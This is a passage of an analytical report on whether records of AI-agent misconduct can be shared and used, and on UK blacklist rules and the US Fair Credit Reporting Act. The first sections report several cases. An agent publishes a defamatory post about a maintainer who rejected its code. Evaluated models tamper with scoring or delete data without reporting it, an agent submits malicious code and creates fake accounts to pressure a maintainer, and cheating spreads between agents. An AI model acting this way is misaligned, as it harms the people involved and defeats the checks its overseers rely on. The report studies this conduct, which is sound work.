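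Hu and colleagues call the A-corp a "constructive complement" to their own diagnosis, so the two papers are less opposed than they look. Both treat a bare agent as poorly suited to carrying a record. They differ mainly on whether to build something better suited or to rely on constraints.

### MJ Rathbun

A case from February 2026 shows what information would have been available for a record. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from the account "crabby-rathbun" because the project required a human contributor. The account belonged to an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. A post of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's website. It accused Shambaugh of prejudice, speculated about his insecurities and presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh estimated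 that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

At first nobody knew who had deployed the agent. GitHub, the site that hosts the code, allows automated accounts if they have a valid email address and a person accepts responsibility for them. The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026) notes that GitHub does not specify whether that person must answer inquiries. The Register wrote to the agent's address and had received no reply by the time it published the article. Activity data in Shambaugh's *Forensics and More Fallout* showed that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the post appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

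The deployer eventually wrote to Shambaugh but stayed anonymous. According to Shambaugh's *The Operator Came Forward*, the deployer described a "social experiment" in which the agent looked for faults in scientific software and fixed them. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for building agents, and the deployer had switched between several models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything it did. The deployer denied ordering the post or reading it in advance, and said they had responded to the complaints only by telling the agent, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* points out that the deployer never explained why the agent kept running for six days afterwards.

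Wexcombe's form would be hard to fill in here. The name field is easy, since the AI Incident Database already uses the system's name, but the deployer could open another account under a different one. The deployer field would be blank, and the model field would list several models, with no way for an outsider to tell which one wrote the post.

A hash of the agent's personality file would not help much either. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained an instruction not to stand down. The agent could edit the file, and the deployer did not know when that instruction was added. The agent also published its own version, which matched the deployer's except for the last several lines, which were missing, so the two would have different hashes.

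Even the central fact of who was behind the post is uncertain. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the deployer directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI.

Hu and colleagues' account fits the case well. The name could not bind the deployer, and nobody could say which combination of model and file had misbehaved. A constraint would probably have helped more. If the software had required the deployer to approve every post about a named person, the agent could not have published this one by itself, which Shambaugh thought it had done with a probability of three in four. The constraint would not have stopped a deployer who wanted the post published.

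Thin identity would have helped in both situations. If GitHub had required an A-corp number with a disclosed owner, Shambaugh could have found the responsible person on the first day, and other maintainers could have refused that person's next agent. But this deployer probably wouldn't have registered voluntarily. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption won't be enough, and Shambaugh also wants rules that make ownership traceable and require platforms to enforce them. A public register of owners would, however, make witch hunts easier. Shambaugh found clues to the deployer's location but kept them to himself because he didn't want to start one.

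### Cheating rates by model and developer

Even when a record is matched to the right system, it is useful only if the system's past conduct helps predict how it will behave on the next job. The best evidence on this comes from tests, where someone knows how many times each model ran.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, began publishing such figures in December 2026. For each of 20 models, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it, which is close to what Stockhand did. The table adds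 the figures for the Claude models and Grok from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
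| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences this large are hard to reconcile with Hu and colleagues' view that an agent's reputation score is systematically misleading. A buyer who knew only that one model had cheated in 0.8% of its runs and another in 62.8% would have good reason to choose the first.

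The developer's name is a much rougher guide. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates, so the name carries some information. But the rates for Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and an entry reading "Google: do not use" would apply equally to Neon and Flash. Gray Swan dates its reports on Neon and Hydrogen only six days apart, yet one model's rate is more than twice the other's.

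An average over 25 scenarios can also hide a high rate of cheating in one of them. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost the same as the two Claude models. That score would reassure most buyers but be useless to a company whose work resembled the bad scenario. The lowest rates may also be based on very few instances of cheating. Faisal reports five repeats of each variant of a scenario. If every scenario had just one variant, a model would do 125 runs, and a rate of 0.8% would mean it cheated once.

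The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the reverse of Gray Swan's result when it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the cheating rates across 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Anthropic's model cheated less often than OpenAI's three. AISI tested older models on different tasks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

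The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is about 13 runs out of 475, which could easily be chance. The true rates are probably higher for all the models, since AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cheating, and it treats its results as lower bounds. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute thinks cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains a model, not only on its capability. A developer can therefore change how often a model cheats between versions.

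### New versions and new surroundings

During AISI's own cybersecurity testing in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on the maintainer. AISI had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reported unauthorised actions online by agents from both companies. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) described one of these actions as an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm.

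*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Interviewing the model before deploying it could therefore have given a deployer false reassurance.

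Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, which suggests that a record of what Mythos 5 did would overstate the danger of its successors. But the newer models also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement might disappear in a setting they did not take for a test, which weakens the replays as evidence about real work.

By contrast, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A language model simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk, and the institute had again switched off safeguards that block such activity. A wholesaler relying on a record about an old version may therefore underestimate how often the new one misbehaves.

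The same version can also behave very differently under different instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 8.5% with the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But a stricter prompt made four of the models cheat more, so a prompt that reduces cheating for one deployer might increase it for another. A record of any of these models would be hard to interpret unless it included the prompt.

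An AI agent's behaviour also depends on what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Some of the effect carried over to a new problem where agents had no teammates' submissions to look at. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

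If Stockhand had been working alongside a badly behaved agent, Wexcombe's record would need to include that, but the form has no field for it. A findings exchange that described cheats in detail might also spread some of the behaviour it was meant to prevent, if members let their agents read it. In Vaid's results, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

### Counting incidents

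The testers counted all their runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Records from ordinary use, like those in the Agent Incident Registry, rarely include that total.

A popular model that misbehaves in 0.8% of runs, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's tests, would produce 800 incidents if customers ran it 100,000 times. A less popular model that misbehaves in 50% of runs, about as often as Grok 4.7, would produce 50 incidents in 100 runs. On a list that counts incidents, the first model would look 16 times worse, although the second is 62.5 times as likely to misbehave in any given run. A wholesaler who trusted the list and switched to the second model would see the share of bad runs rise from 0.8% to 50%.

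Dividing by the number of runs reliably fixes the order only if people report incidents at similar rates. Suppose users of the first model report every incident, while users of the second report one in ten. The recorded rates are then 0.8% and 5%, so the order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 62.5 times to about six. If users of the second model report only one incident in a hundred, its recorded rate is about 0.5%, and it wrongly looks safer than the first.

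An empty record can mislead in the same way. A model with no incidents in 100 runs could still have a true incident rate of about 3%, nearly four times the rate of the model with 800 entries.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unadjusted accounts of misbehaving agents from public posts and describes them as reports, not verified events. An automated classifier rated 1,468 of them as negligible and 121 as severe. The totals don't measure how often people used the agents successfully, so a list built from them would presumably put the most popular coding agents near the top, along with those whose users complain most readily.

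Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose a better kind of record in *AgentReputation*, but they haven't tested it. Each agent would have a separate card for each type of work, showing how many tasks it had done, how many had succeeded and how rigorously the results had been checked. In their example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests. A newer agent has done only 50, at 88%, but has also done 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate as judged by expert reviewers. The cards would favour the newer agent for a security audit, even though a single score would favour the first.

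Their design has its own problems, including reviewers who collude with agents and experts who disagree. It also needs information that a customer like Wexcombe doesn't have. A useful card for Stockhand would show how many times it had merged duplicate records without deleting anything. If anyone has that count, it is probably Pellow & Dray.

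## What does the UK ban on blacklists prohibit?

Sharing a record may be unlawful even if it is accurate and matched to the right system. The most direct prohibition in Great Britain is a set of regulations against blacklists, which the government introduced in 2010 after a secret blacklist was exposed in the construction industry. The ban concerns only trade unionists, so most shared records of misconduct fall outside it.

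### The Consulting Association

The construction blacklist belonged to the Consulting Association, a covert vetting service run by Ian Kerr. Member firms sent it the names of job applicants, and Kerr's office checked them against its files. The Information Commissioner, who enforces UK data protection law, announced in March 2009 that he had uncovered the service. According to the UK Government's consultation response, *The Blacklisting of Trade Unionists* (2009), Kerr held records on about 3,300 people, and many of the records covered union membership and activities. Personnel Today reported that 40 construction companies had subscribed.

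At the time, no law specifically banned blacklists. In 1999, Parliament had given ministers the power to ban lists of trade unionists. The government published draft regulations in 2003 but shelved them because the evidence suggested that such lists had died out in the early 1990s. The Consulting Association and its members knew that the lists still existed but did not correct the mistake.

The Commissioner therefore had to rely on data protection law and prosecuted Kerr for failing to register as a holder of personal data (information relating to identifiable living people). The Crown Court fined Kerr £5,000, or about £1.50 for each person in the files. The Commissioner also served enforcement notices on fourteen of the firms. These barred the firms from using Kerr's data and required them to be open with applicants about any information they obtained from third parties. Unions complained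 that Kerr's offence was technical and that nobody had prosecuted the firms.

Listed workers could claim compensation for damage and distress under data protection law, and some had begun to do so by the end of 2009. The unions wanted a compensation scheme funded by a levy on the subscribers, but the government refused because it did not want to impose new penalties for past conduct. In 2016 several large construction firms settled High Court claims by hundreds of listed workers.

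Workers had little chance of discovering the list for themselves, although some told the government about long runs of refusals.

### The two tests for a prohibited list

*The Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) took effect on March 2, 2010. Nobody may compile, use, sell or supply a prohibited list, which is a list that meets both of these tests:

- **Contents:** it includes details of people who are or have been members of trade unions, or who take part or have taken part in union activities.
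- **Purpose:** somebody compiled it so that employers or employment agencies could use it to discriminate in recruitment or in the treatment of workers.

Discrimination here means treating someone less favourably than another person because of union membership or union activities. Other kinds of unfairness don't count.

The contents test is easy to meet. *The Blacklisting of Trade Unionists* (2010), official guidance from the then Department for Business, Innovation and Skills, says that "details" could include names, addresses, occupations, work histories, photographs or links to websites, in any language or code. Millions of people belong to unions, so an ordinary staff directory will often meet the test, but it is still lawful because nobody compiled it to discriminate against union members. But a list that never mentions unions can be prohibited if its purpose is to keep union members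 out.

The Regulations do not define union activities. BIS gives examples such as attending meetings, writing for a union journal, standing for office and acting as a safety representative. It thinks taking part in an official strike would probably count too, but not taking part in one the union had not authorised.

A list is prohibited if even one of its purposes is unlawful. Suppose some building firms pool the names of 300 former workers. They dismissed 290 of them for theft or violence, and added the other ten because they had organised union meetings, so that the firms could refuse to hire them. The whole list is prohibited, and BIS says that the protections cover everyone on it, including the 290. A firm that looked up only the workers dismissed for theft would still be using a prohibited list.

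Firms can't avoid the ban by splitting the list up. A list generally needs details of at least two people, so an isolated record about one person doesn't count. But if forty firms each kept a file on one worker, and a shared search tool connected the files, the files could together form a list. BIS thinks even posts on blogs and forums might qualify if somebody had organised them systematically or linked them through a search engine.

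Under the 2010 Regulations, "use" of a list includes using information it contains, so the ban covers an employer who telephones the list's keeper to check a name without seeing the list. The Regulations apply only in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has parallel rules in *The Employment Relations (Northern Ireland) Order 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2014* (2014). But moving the list to a server abroad would not protect a British employer. Relying on the information can still be unlawful if the supplier would have broken the ban by supplying it in Great Britain.

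### Five exceptions

The 2010 Regulations contain five exceptions, some of which excuse only certain acts.

| Who is exempt | Acts excused | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| An unwitting supplier, such as a postal service | Supplying | The supplier does not know that the list is prohibited and could not reasonably be expected to know |
| A journalist or whistleblower | Compiling, using, supplying | The main purpose is to reveal a breach or possible breach; nobody's information is published without their consent; the public interest justifies the act |
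| Someone filling a post that calls for union knowledge, or a union office open only to members | Compiling, using, selling, supplying | The main purpose is to apply that requirement; a demand for union knowledge must also be reasonable |
| Someone acting under the law | Compiling, using, selling, supplying | Legislation, a rule of law or a court order requires or authorises the act |
| Someone involved in legal proceedings or legal advice | Using, supplying | The act is necessary to determine whether someone has complied with the Regulations |

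BIS describes the fourth exception as covering people who must comply with a legal requirement, but under the Regulations it also covers acts that the law authorises without requiring them. Parliament could therefore protect a register by authorising it, without requiring anyone to keep it.

The ban has no general exception for safety or crime prevention. The building firms could not defend their list of 300 on the ground that it kept violent people off building sites. They could, however, make a new list that left out the ten organisers and did not aim to exclude trade unionists.

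### Claims and compensation

Under the 2010 Regulations, someone who loses a job opportunity because of a prohibited list can complain to an employment tribunal if the employer broke the ban itself, or relied on information from someone it knew or should have known had broken it. Similar rights cover refusals by employment agencies, dismissals and other harm to people already in work.

Refusing someone a job includes ignoring their application, persuading them to withdraw it, or making an offer so poor that no reasonable employer who wanted to fill the post would make it. BIS would also protect applicants rejected because an employer wrongly believed they were on a blacklist. It advises employers to find out how a vetting service gathers its information before they use the service.

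Blacklists are usually secret, so the Regulations make their use easier to prove. If, without another explanation, the facts would allow the tribunal to conclude that the employer had used a blacklist, it must do so unless the employer shows otherwise. In BIS's example, a qualified applicant proves that their name was on a list, that the employer subscribed to it, and that the employer turned them down several times. The employer must then give a credible alternative explanation. But the applicant first has to discover that the list exists and who subscribes to it, which the people in Kerr's files could hardly have done before 2009.

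The tribunal can also bring the compiler or distributor of the list into the case and make them pay some or all of the compensation. In 2010 the minimum award was £5,000 and the maximum was £65,300, and an award could include compensation for injured feelings. The 2010 Regulations set the same maximum for workers who were not employees if the employer ended their contract because of a list.

A claimant can sue in the county court, or the Court of Session in Scotland, instead of going to a tribunal. BIS says that court awards have no minimum or maximum, and claimants generally have six years to sue. Unions and other organisations can sue too if a breach has cost them money or might. The court can order the defendant to stop using the list, and disobeying that order is contempt of court. A claimant cannot collect compensation from both the tribunal and the court for the same conduct. However,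 Employment Cases Update's *Employment Relations Act 1999 (Blacklists) Regulations 2010* (2010) notes that someone with a tribunal case can still ask the court for an order against the list.

The Regulations originally gave people three months to complain to a tribunal, or longer if that was just and equitable. For events since October 1, 2026, the limit for most tribunal claims is six months, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Changes to the Employment Rights Act with effect from 1st October 2026* (2026), a union notice, though this may not cover blacklist claims. Under the UK Government's *Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), the cap on compensatory awards for unfair dismissal is due to end in January 2027. That would presumably help someone dismissed because of a blacklist, but not an applicant who was refused a job.

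Hazards' *New blacklisting regulations "too weak"* (2010) reported that the construction union UCATT was "bitterly disappointed" with the Regulations and thought them too weak to prevent blacklisting. Unions had asked for criminal offences and for a public authority to investigate allegations, but the government provided neither. Their criticism has some merit, since it took a regulator to uncover Kerr's files, while the Regulations rely mainly on the people harmed to bring claims.

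### Lists of people dismissed for misconduct

Suppose forty shops share a list of people they have dismissed for violence or fraud, and none of them hires anyone on it. A third of those people may well be union members, in which case the list meets the contents test. But if nobody compiled it to discriminate against trade unionists, it fails the purpose test and is not a prohibited list, even if the shops share it and agree to act on it.

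The government chose this limit deliberately. During the 2009 consultation, the shopworkers' union USDAW objected to the National Staff Dismissal Register, a list used in retail, and other unions argued for a ban on all blacklisting, whether or not it related to unions. Employers' organisations wanted to keep vetting applicants. One of them, the Heating and Ventilating Contractors' Association, said employers needed to weed out "trouble-makers, criminal elements or other undesirable people".

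The UK Government largely sided with the employers. It kept what it called a "tight focus" on union lists and expected this to leave virtually all vetting unaffected, provided it was proportionate and complied with employment and data protection law. But if employers use "trouble-maker" to cover both someone who hits a colleague and someone who organises a strike, they may turn a lawful list of violent people into a prohibited one.

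The guidance on compensation also distinguishes between misconduct and union activity. If one of the 290 people on the building firms' mixed list had attacked a colleague, he could still bring a claim, because everyone on a prohibited list is protected. But BIS says a tribunal might reduce or set aside the £5,000 minimum award if the claimant was listed for reasons unrelated to unions, such as violent or unsafe conduct at work. He might therefore receive very little, even though the list was unlawful, while a union organiser on it could receive the full award.

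### What the Employment Rights Act 2025 adds

Section 67 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2025) has been in force since February 18, 2026. It widens the government's power to make regulations about blacklists but doesn't itself prohibit any more of them. There are three main changes:

- The government may now cover lists intended for users other than employers and employment agencies.
- It may ban the use of a list of trade unionists for discrimination even if nobody compiled the list for that purpose. It may also ban selling or supplying a list with a view to such use.
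- It may treat a person who causes someone else to do something as having done it themselves. This could matter if a main contractor gets a vetting firm to check names on its behalf.

Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, a guide for personnel departments, summarises the planned changes as covering lists created by predictive technology, lists prepared without discriminatory intent but used to discriminate, and lists compiled by third parties. Section 67 does not mention predictive technology, but the new power can cover such lists because it depends on how people use a list, not how they made it. The reference to third parties is a little misleading because the existing ban already applies to anyone who compiles a prohibited list, including a third party like Kerr.

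The new regulations on blacklists are due in April 2027, according to The Global Recruiter's *Employment Rights Act Timeline* (2026). The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026) records an update to the timetable on October 22. The government does not seem to have published a draft of the regulations or opened a consultation on them. It may not use all of its new power, and the two tests from 2010 still apply until it acts.

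### Three lists involving AI systems

The simplest version of the forty wholesalers' exclusion list would name only AI systems, such as Stockhand 1.4, and describe what they did. It would not meet the contents test for a prohibited list because it has no details of any trade unionist, so these regulations would allow it. That would be true even if all forty wholesalers had promised to refuse every system on the list, and whether or not an AI system could ever count as a worker.

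Adding the deployer's name would make little difference. If Jonas Dray belonged to a union, an entry for Pellow & Dray might contain details of a union member. But the wholesalers would still have compiled the list because of what the software did. The regulations due in 2027 are unlikely to change this, since the new power also covers only the use of lists with details of trade unionists for discrimination.

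Now suppose the wholesalers add the names of the 60 employees who reported the incidents, including Wexcombe's office manager, so that members can ring them with questions. Twelve of these employees belong to unions, so the list now meets the contents test. It is still lawful under the 2010 rules because nobody compiled it to discriminate.

That would change if the wholesalers marked which reporters were union safety representatives, so that members could avoid hiring them. The ban would then cover the whole list and protect all 60 people, including the office manager, even if she had never joined a union. The wholesalers could not defend the list by showing that most of it was about software.

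One of the wholesalers might misuse a contact list that they compiled innocently. For example, a recruiter might recognise an applicant from the list as a union representative who reported three incidents, and reject her for being a union representative. She would have no claim under the 2010 Regulations because the list does not meet the purpose test, though other union law may help her. The new regulations could make this use of the list unlawful.

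These rules probably would not help Wexcombe's office manager if a recruiter rejected her only for complaining about software. Reporting a deleted database is part of her job, not a union activity. A safety representative who reported the same thing on behalf of union members would have a better argument, because BIS counts acting as a safety representative as a union activity.

In the last case, software compiles the list. A warehouse company with 1,000 staff collects their complaints about its AI agents and uses a program to rank employees by the number they file, to decide who needs training. Twenty union representatives, who pass on colleagues' complaints, file five each, and nobody else files more than two. The representatives fill the top twenty places, although the program has no information about union membership.

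The ranking meets the contents test but probably not the purpose test, because the company wanted it to plan its training. If its managers noticed who was at the top and then ordered a new ranking every month to help them choose whom to keep, a claimant could argue that they were now compiling lists to discriminate.

The company might also sell the ranking to a recruitment agency. MyLawyer's *Trade union blacklists* gives a similar example of the gap the new regulations should close, in which AI compiles a list for one purpose and somebody later sells or uses it for another. If the agency used the ranking because it picked out union representatives, the new regulations could cover the agency. They could also cover the company if it sold the ranking with that use in mind.

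But suppose the agency knows nothing about the unions and rejects everyone with five or more complaints because it expects them to be difficult. It turns away all twenty representatives and nobody else. It is doubtful whether the agency is using the ranking "for the purposes of discrimination", as section 67 requires. The new power removes the need to show that the compiler meant to discriminate, but seems to keep that requirement for the user. If so, the government could not fully close this gap by regulation, and the representatives would have to rely on the shifted burden of proof, assuming the new regulations keep it. They could point to the pattern of rejections, and the agency would then have to convince a tribunal that unions had nothing to do with it.

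## What do US laws require of a shared employment record?

American employers could share a list of people they had dismissed for theft, as the British shops could. But whoever ran the list would probably owe duties to everyone on it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, even if the list had nothing to do with unions. Congress passed the Act in 1970, and it covers reports to employers as well as to lenders. Its supporters were already worried about computers. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a complaint filed by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice in January 2026, quotes a warning from the 1970 debates that "a stolid and unthinking machine" could ruin a person's reputation and make them unemployable.

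### When a pool becomes a reporting agency

The Act applies only to consumer reports. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* contains three linked definitions:

- A consumer is an individual, which leaves out companies and AI systems.
- A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency about an individual's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life. Somebody must use it, collect it or expect to use it in deciding whether that person can have a job, personal credit, insurance or certain other things.
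- A consumer reporting agency is a person or organisation that regularly assembles or evaluates information on individuals in order to supply such reports to third parties. It may do this for fees, for dues or "on a cooperative nonprofit basis".

The last phrase could describe an industry association. If forty wholesalers ran a shared database of former staff through their trade body, making it free would not exempt them from the Act. Decisions about a job include hiring, promoting, reassigning and keeping someone. Courts disagree about whether the Act also covers independent contractors.

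Suppose the forty wholesalers are American, and one of them, Wexcombe Tiles, dismisses a stock clerk, Ned Farrow, for taking $60 worth of tiles. Another wholesaler phones, and Wexcombe's office manager describes what happened. The Act does not cover the call, because its definition of a consumer report excludes information solely about dealings between the individual and whoever is reporting. J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which publishes guidance for employers, gives the similar example of an employer describing an employee's job performance. Wexcombe could also pass its account to other companies under the same ownership.

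Suppose all forty wholesalers send such accounts to their association, which answers members' questions about applicants. The association never employed Farrow, so it can't be reporting its own dealings with him. It regularly assembles information about individuals, and its members use the answers to decide whom to hire. It is therefore probably a consumer reporting agency, and its answer about Farrow is a consumer report, even if it repeats word for word what the office manager could lawfully have said on the phone.

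Since 2003, a separate exception in the Act has excluded from "consumer reports" communications to an employer from an investigation of suspected misconduct at work, or of compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. Without this exception, if Wexcombe had hired an outside investigator to find out who was taking the tiles, her findings might have counted as a consumer report. Wexcombe would then have had to ask Farrow's permission first, which would have warned him. An employer that dismisses someone because of such a communication must give them a summary of it afterwards, but can usually keep the investigator's sources secret.

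Under the exception, the findings may go only to the employer and its agents, government bodies, a self-regulatory organisation with authority over the employer or the employee, and wherever else the law requires. A stock exchange can be such an organisation, but a wholesalers' association with no regulatory power over its members probably can't. Wexcombe would lose the exception if it sent the investigator's report to the shared database.

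| How the information travels | Is it a consumer report? |
|---|---|
| Wexcombe marks Farrow "do not rehire" in its own files | No |
| Wexcombe tells another wholesaler what it saw him do | No |
| An investigator reports on him to Wexcombe alone | No, but Wexcombe owes him a summary if it acts on the report |
| The association collects members' accounts and answers questions about applicants | Probably |

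### What happens to Farrow's entry

Two years later, Farrow applies for a warehouse job with another wholesaler, Brackley Supply. The association may release his entry only for a purpose listed in the Act, such as employment, and must take reasonable steps to check who is asking and why. It therefore couldn't post its entries about people on a public website, as the AI incident registries do with theirs.

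Before requesting the report, Brackley must tell Farrow in a separate document that it intends to get one, and he must agree in writing. He can refuse, but Brackley may then stop considering him. Brackley must also certify to the association that it has taken these steps, will give the required notice before rejecting him and will not use the report to break equal-opportunity laws. The association may not supply the report without this certificate, as Outten & Golden and Towards Justice emphasise.

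The association must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". A wrong entry doesn't automatically mean it has broken the law. But if it matched people by name alone and sent Brackley an entry about a different Ned Farrow, it would have trouble defending that procedure as reasonable. Wexcombe also must not supply information it knows to be false, and it must investigate if the association passes on a dispute from Farrow.

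If Brackley plans to reject Farrow even partly because of the entry, it must first send him a copy of the report and a written description of his rights. The Act doesn't set a number of days between this notice and the rejection, but Farrow needs enough time to respond. Telling him afterwards would do little good, because Brackley might already have hired someone else.

Farrow can ask the association for everything in his file, including its sources, and dispute anything he thinks is wrong. The association normally has 30 days to investigate, free of charge, and must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or can't verify. If the investigation doesn't settle the dispute, he can add a short statement to the file. He has none of these rights over a no-rehire record kept inside one company.

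An agency also generally may not report adverse information more than seven years old, except for criminal convictions. This limit does not apply to jobs with an expected salary of $75,000 or more. After seven years, the $60 theft would disappear from reports about Farrow for most warehouse jobs, but it could reappear if he applied to become a finance director.

If the association broke these rules through carelessness, Farrow could recover his losses from the breach, plus legal costs. Those losses could be hard to prove, since he might not have got the job anyway. For a wilful breach, he could instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court could add punitive damages. A class action could turn these small sums into a large one. If the association had wilfully refused to show 500 people their files, it could owe them between $50,000 and $500,000 before any punitive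 damages.

### Esteem and *Goode v. LexisNexis*

The closest human precedent is Esteem, a database that American retailers used to identify applicants with a history of theft or fraud. *Goode v. LexisNexis Risk & Information Analytics Group, Inc* (DuBois, 2012), an opinion by a federal judge in Pennsylvania, describes how it allegedly worked. Members paid a fee based on the size of their workforce and had to contribute reports of their own theft incidents. LexisNexis, which ran the database, checked applicants and employees against these reports. When it found a match, it graded the person by criteria it had agreed with the member and could label them "noncompetitive".

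A member could report someone only if it had referred the incident for prosecution or if the person had admitted guilt in a signed statement. That standard looks fairly demanding, and it is stricter than KYA's, which lets anyone report an AI agent with one line of evidence. But how much a signed admission proves depends on how the employer obtained it. In *Retailers track worker thefts in databases* (New York Times, 2013), Clifford and Silver-Greenberg found that some workers questioned by store security had signed statements without realising that they were admitting theft or that the statements would go into a database. Many entries contained few details and involved no criminal charge.

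In 2008, the discount store Forman Mills accused Keesha Goode, a clerk, of failing to ring up $34.97 worth of goods for a former employee. She told the newspaper that she wrote a statement after nearly two hours of questioning because she was afraid of going to jail. In it she wrote that she had only been doing her job. Forman Mills dismissed her, and Esteem recorded a "verified admission" of "theft of merchandise".

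In May 2009, Goode applied to Family Dollar and received a letter about the match, which LexisNexis had sent on Family Dollar's letterhead. She disputed the theft and asked for her whole file. In August, LexisNexis replied that it had reinvestigated and that the information "was reported accurately", and sent another copy of the report she already had. She wrote back to ask what it was relying on and got no answer. LexisNexis may only have checked that its entry matched what Forman Mills had sent, which would not have shown whether she had stolen anything.

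The other plaintiff, Victoria Goodman, signed a statement at Dollar General in 2006 that appears to be in two different handwritings. One part describes the incident. The other reads, "I really thought I bought the fan," and denies any intention to steal it. Goodman then worked at Rite Aid for three years. When she applied for a promotion in November 2009, Rite Aid checked Esteem and fired her. She should have received a notice before the decision, but LexisNexis sent it two days afterward. She later won her job back through a union grievance.

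LexisNexis did not include the signed statements in its reports to members. An employer that read Goodman's statement might have doubted the entry, or at least asked her about it, but the report gave only the match and the grade. Rite Aid also had three years of its own experience with her, which was probably better evidence about her work than a disputed incident at another shop.

LexisNexis asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage DuBois had to assume that the plaintiffs' plausible allegations were true, so he did not decide whether LexisNexis had broken the law. The company argued that it had only supplied information and that the employers had made the decisions. DuBois disagreed. The employers had allegedly accepted LexisNexis's grades without any review of their own, so labelling someone "noncompetitive" was itself an adverse decision, and LexisNexis had made it before sending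 any notice.

He contrasted this with an earlier case in which IBM sent an applicant the report and considered his explanation before withdrawing its offer. If the members of an exclusion list automatically refuse everyone on it, the association that runs the list could be in much the same position as LexisNexis. Members of a findings exchange who hear the applicant's side before deciding are more like IBM. The association running the exchange would still have an agency's other duties, but it would have a better argument that it hadn't made the decision itself.

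DuBois called the question close but found LexisNexis's reading of the law on notices reasonable enough that any breach was not wilful. The plaintiffs could therefore recover only actual losses and legal costs on that claim. He was much less sympathetic to LexisNexis about the missing statements, which were the only evidence of the alleged thefts. Nobody could effectively challenge an entry without them. He allowed a claim that LexisNexis had wilfully withheld them, which could lead to punitive damages.

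LexisNexis eventually settled. According to Bucher (2014), it agreed to suspend Esteem and to follow stricter rules if it used the database again to check job applicants. About 3,000 people who had requested or disputed their reports but did not get a copy were to receive about $800 each, near the top of the $100 to $1,000 range, for a total of roughly $2.4 million. A second group, whose complaint concerned the notices, would get no money but could still sue individually. DuBois gave the settlement preliminary approval on August 1, 2014, and scheduled a final hearing for December.

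Clifford and Silver-Greenberg cite an industry estimate that employee theft accounted for about 44% of retailers' missing merchandise in 2011, worth about $15 billion. Even so, Home Depot had stopped using Esteem by 2013, and the head of one background-check company said he would not sell such a product because it was too risky. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had also settled charges against another provider, HireRight, over inaccurate records and obstacles to disputing them.

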